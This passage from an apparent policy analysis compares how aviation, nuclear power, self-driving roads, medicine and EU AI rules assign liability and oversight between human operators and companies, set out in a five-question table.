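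The argument for company liability is strongest where the company has told the user to stop overseeing the system. Where it has not, responsibility should depend on what each party could realistically have done, and both will often be responsible.

### Five sectors compared

The table compares the sectors on the same five questions. The roads entry describes the UK Act as it will work once fully in force, and the entry for general AI rules describes the EU's AI Act and product liability law as they will work once both apply.

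| Sector | Who is named? | What is certified? | What can the human do? | Who pays? | Who investigates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The captain, the airline and the manufacturer | The aircraft's design, the airline and the pilots | Refuse to fly, take over, and break rules in an emergency | Usually the airline's insurer, and the manufacturer if the design was at fault | An independent agency that does not assign blame |
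| Nuclear power | The company that holds the plant's licence, and its licensed operators | The plant and, in the US, each operator | Shut the reactor down, and depart from the licence in an emergency | Under the main treaties, the licence holder alone, without fault | Mainly the nuclear regulator |
| Roads | The authorised self-driving entity, and a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | The self-driving feature, for stated places and conditions | Take over after a warning, or advise the car remotely | The car's insurer, which can recover from the company | Inspectors who do not assign blame, and separately the regulator |
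| Medicine | The clinician, or the developer if it has accepted liability | The clinician, and software that counts as a medical device | Reject advice, but often only act on the result of an autonomous test | The clinician's or hospital's insurer, or the developer's | Usually the hospital and the device regulator |
| General AI rules | The provider and the deployer, but not the overseer personally | High-risk systems, often by the provider's own assessment | Override or stop the system, if given the time and authority | The manufacturer for injuries from defects; for most other harm, whoever the victim can prove was at fault | The provider first, then a public authority |
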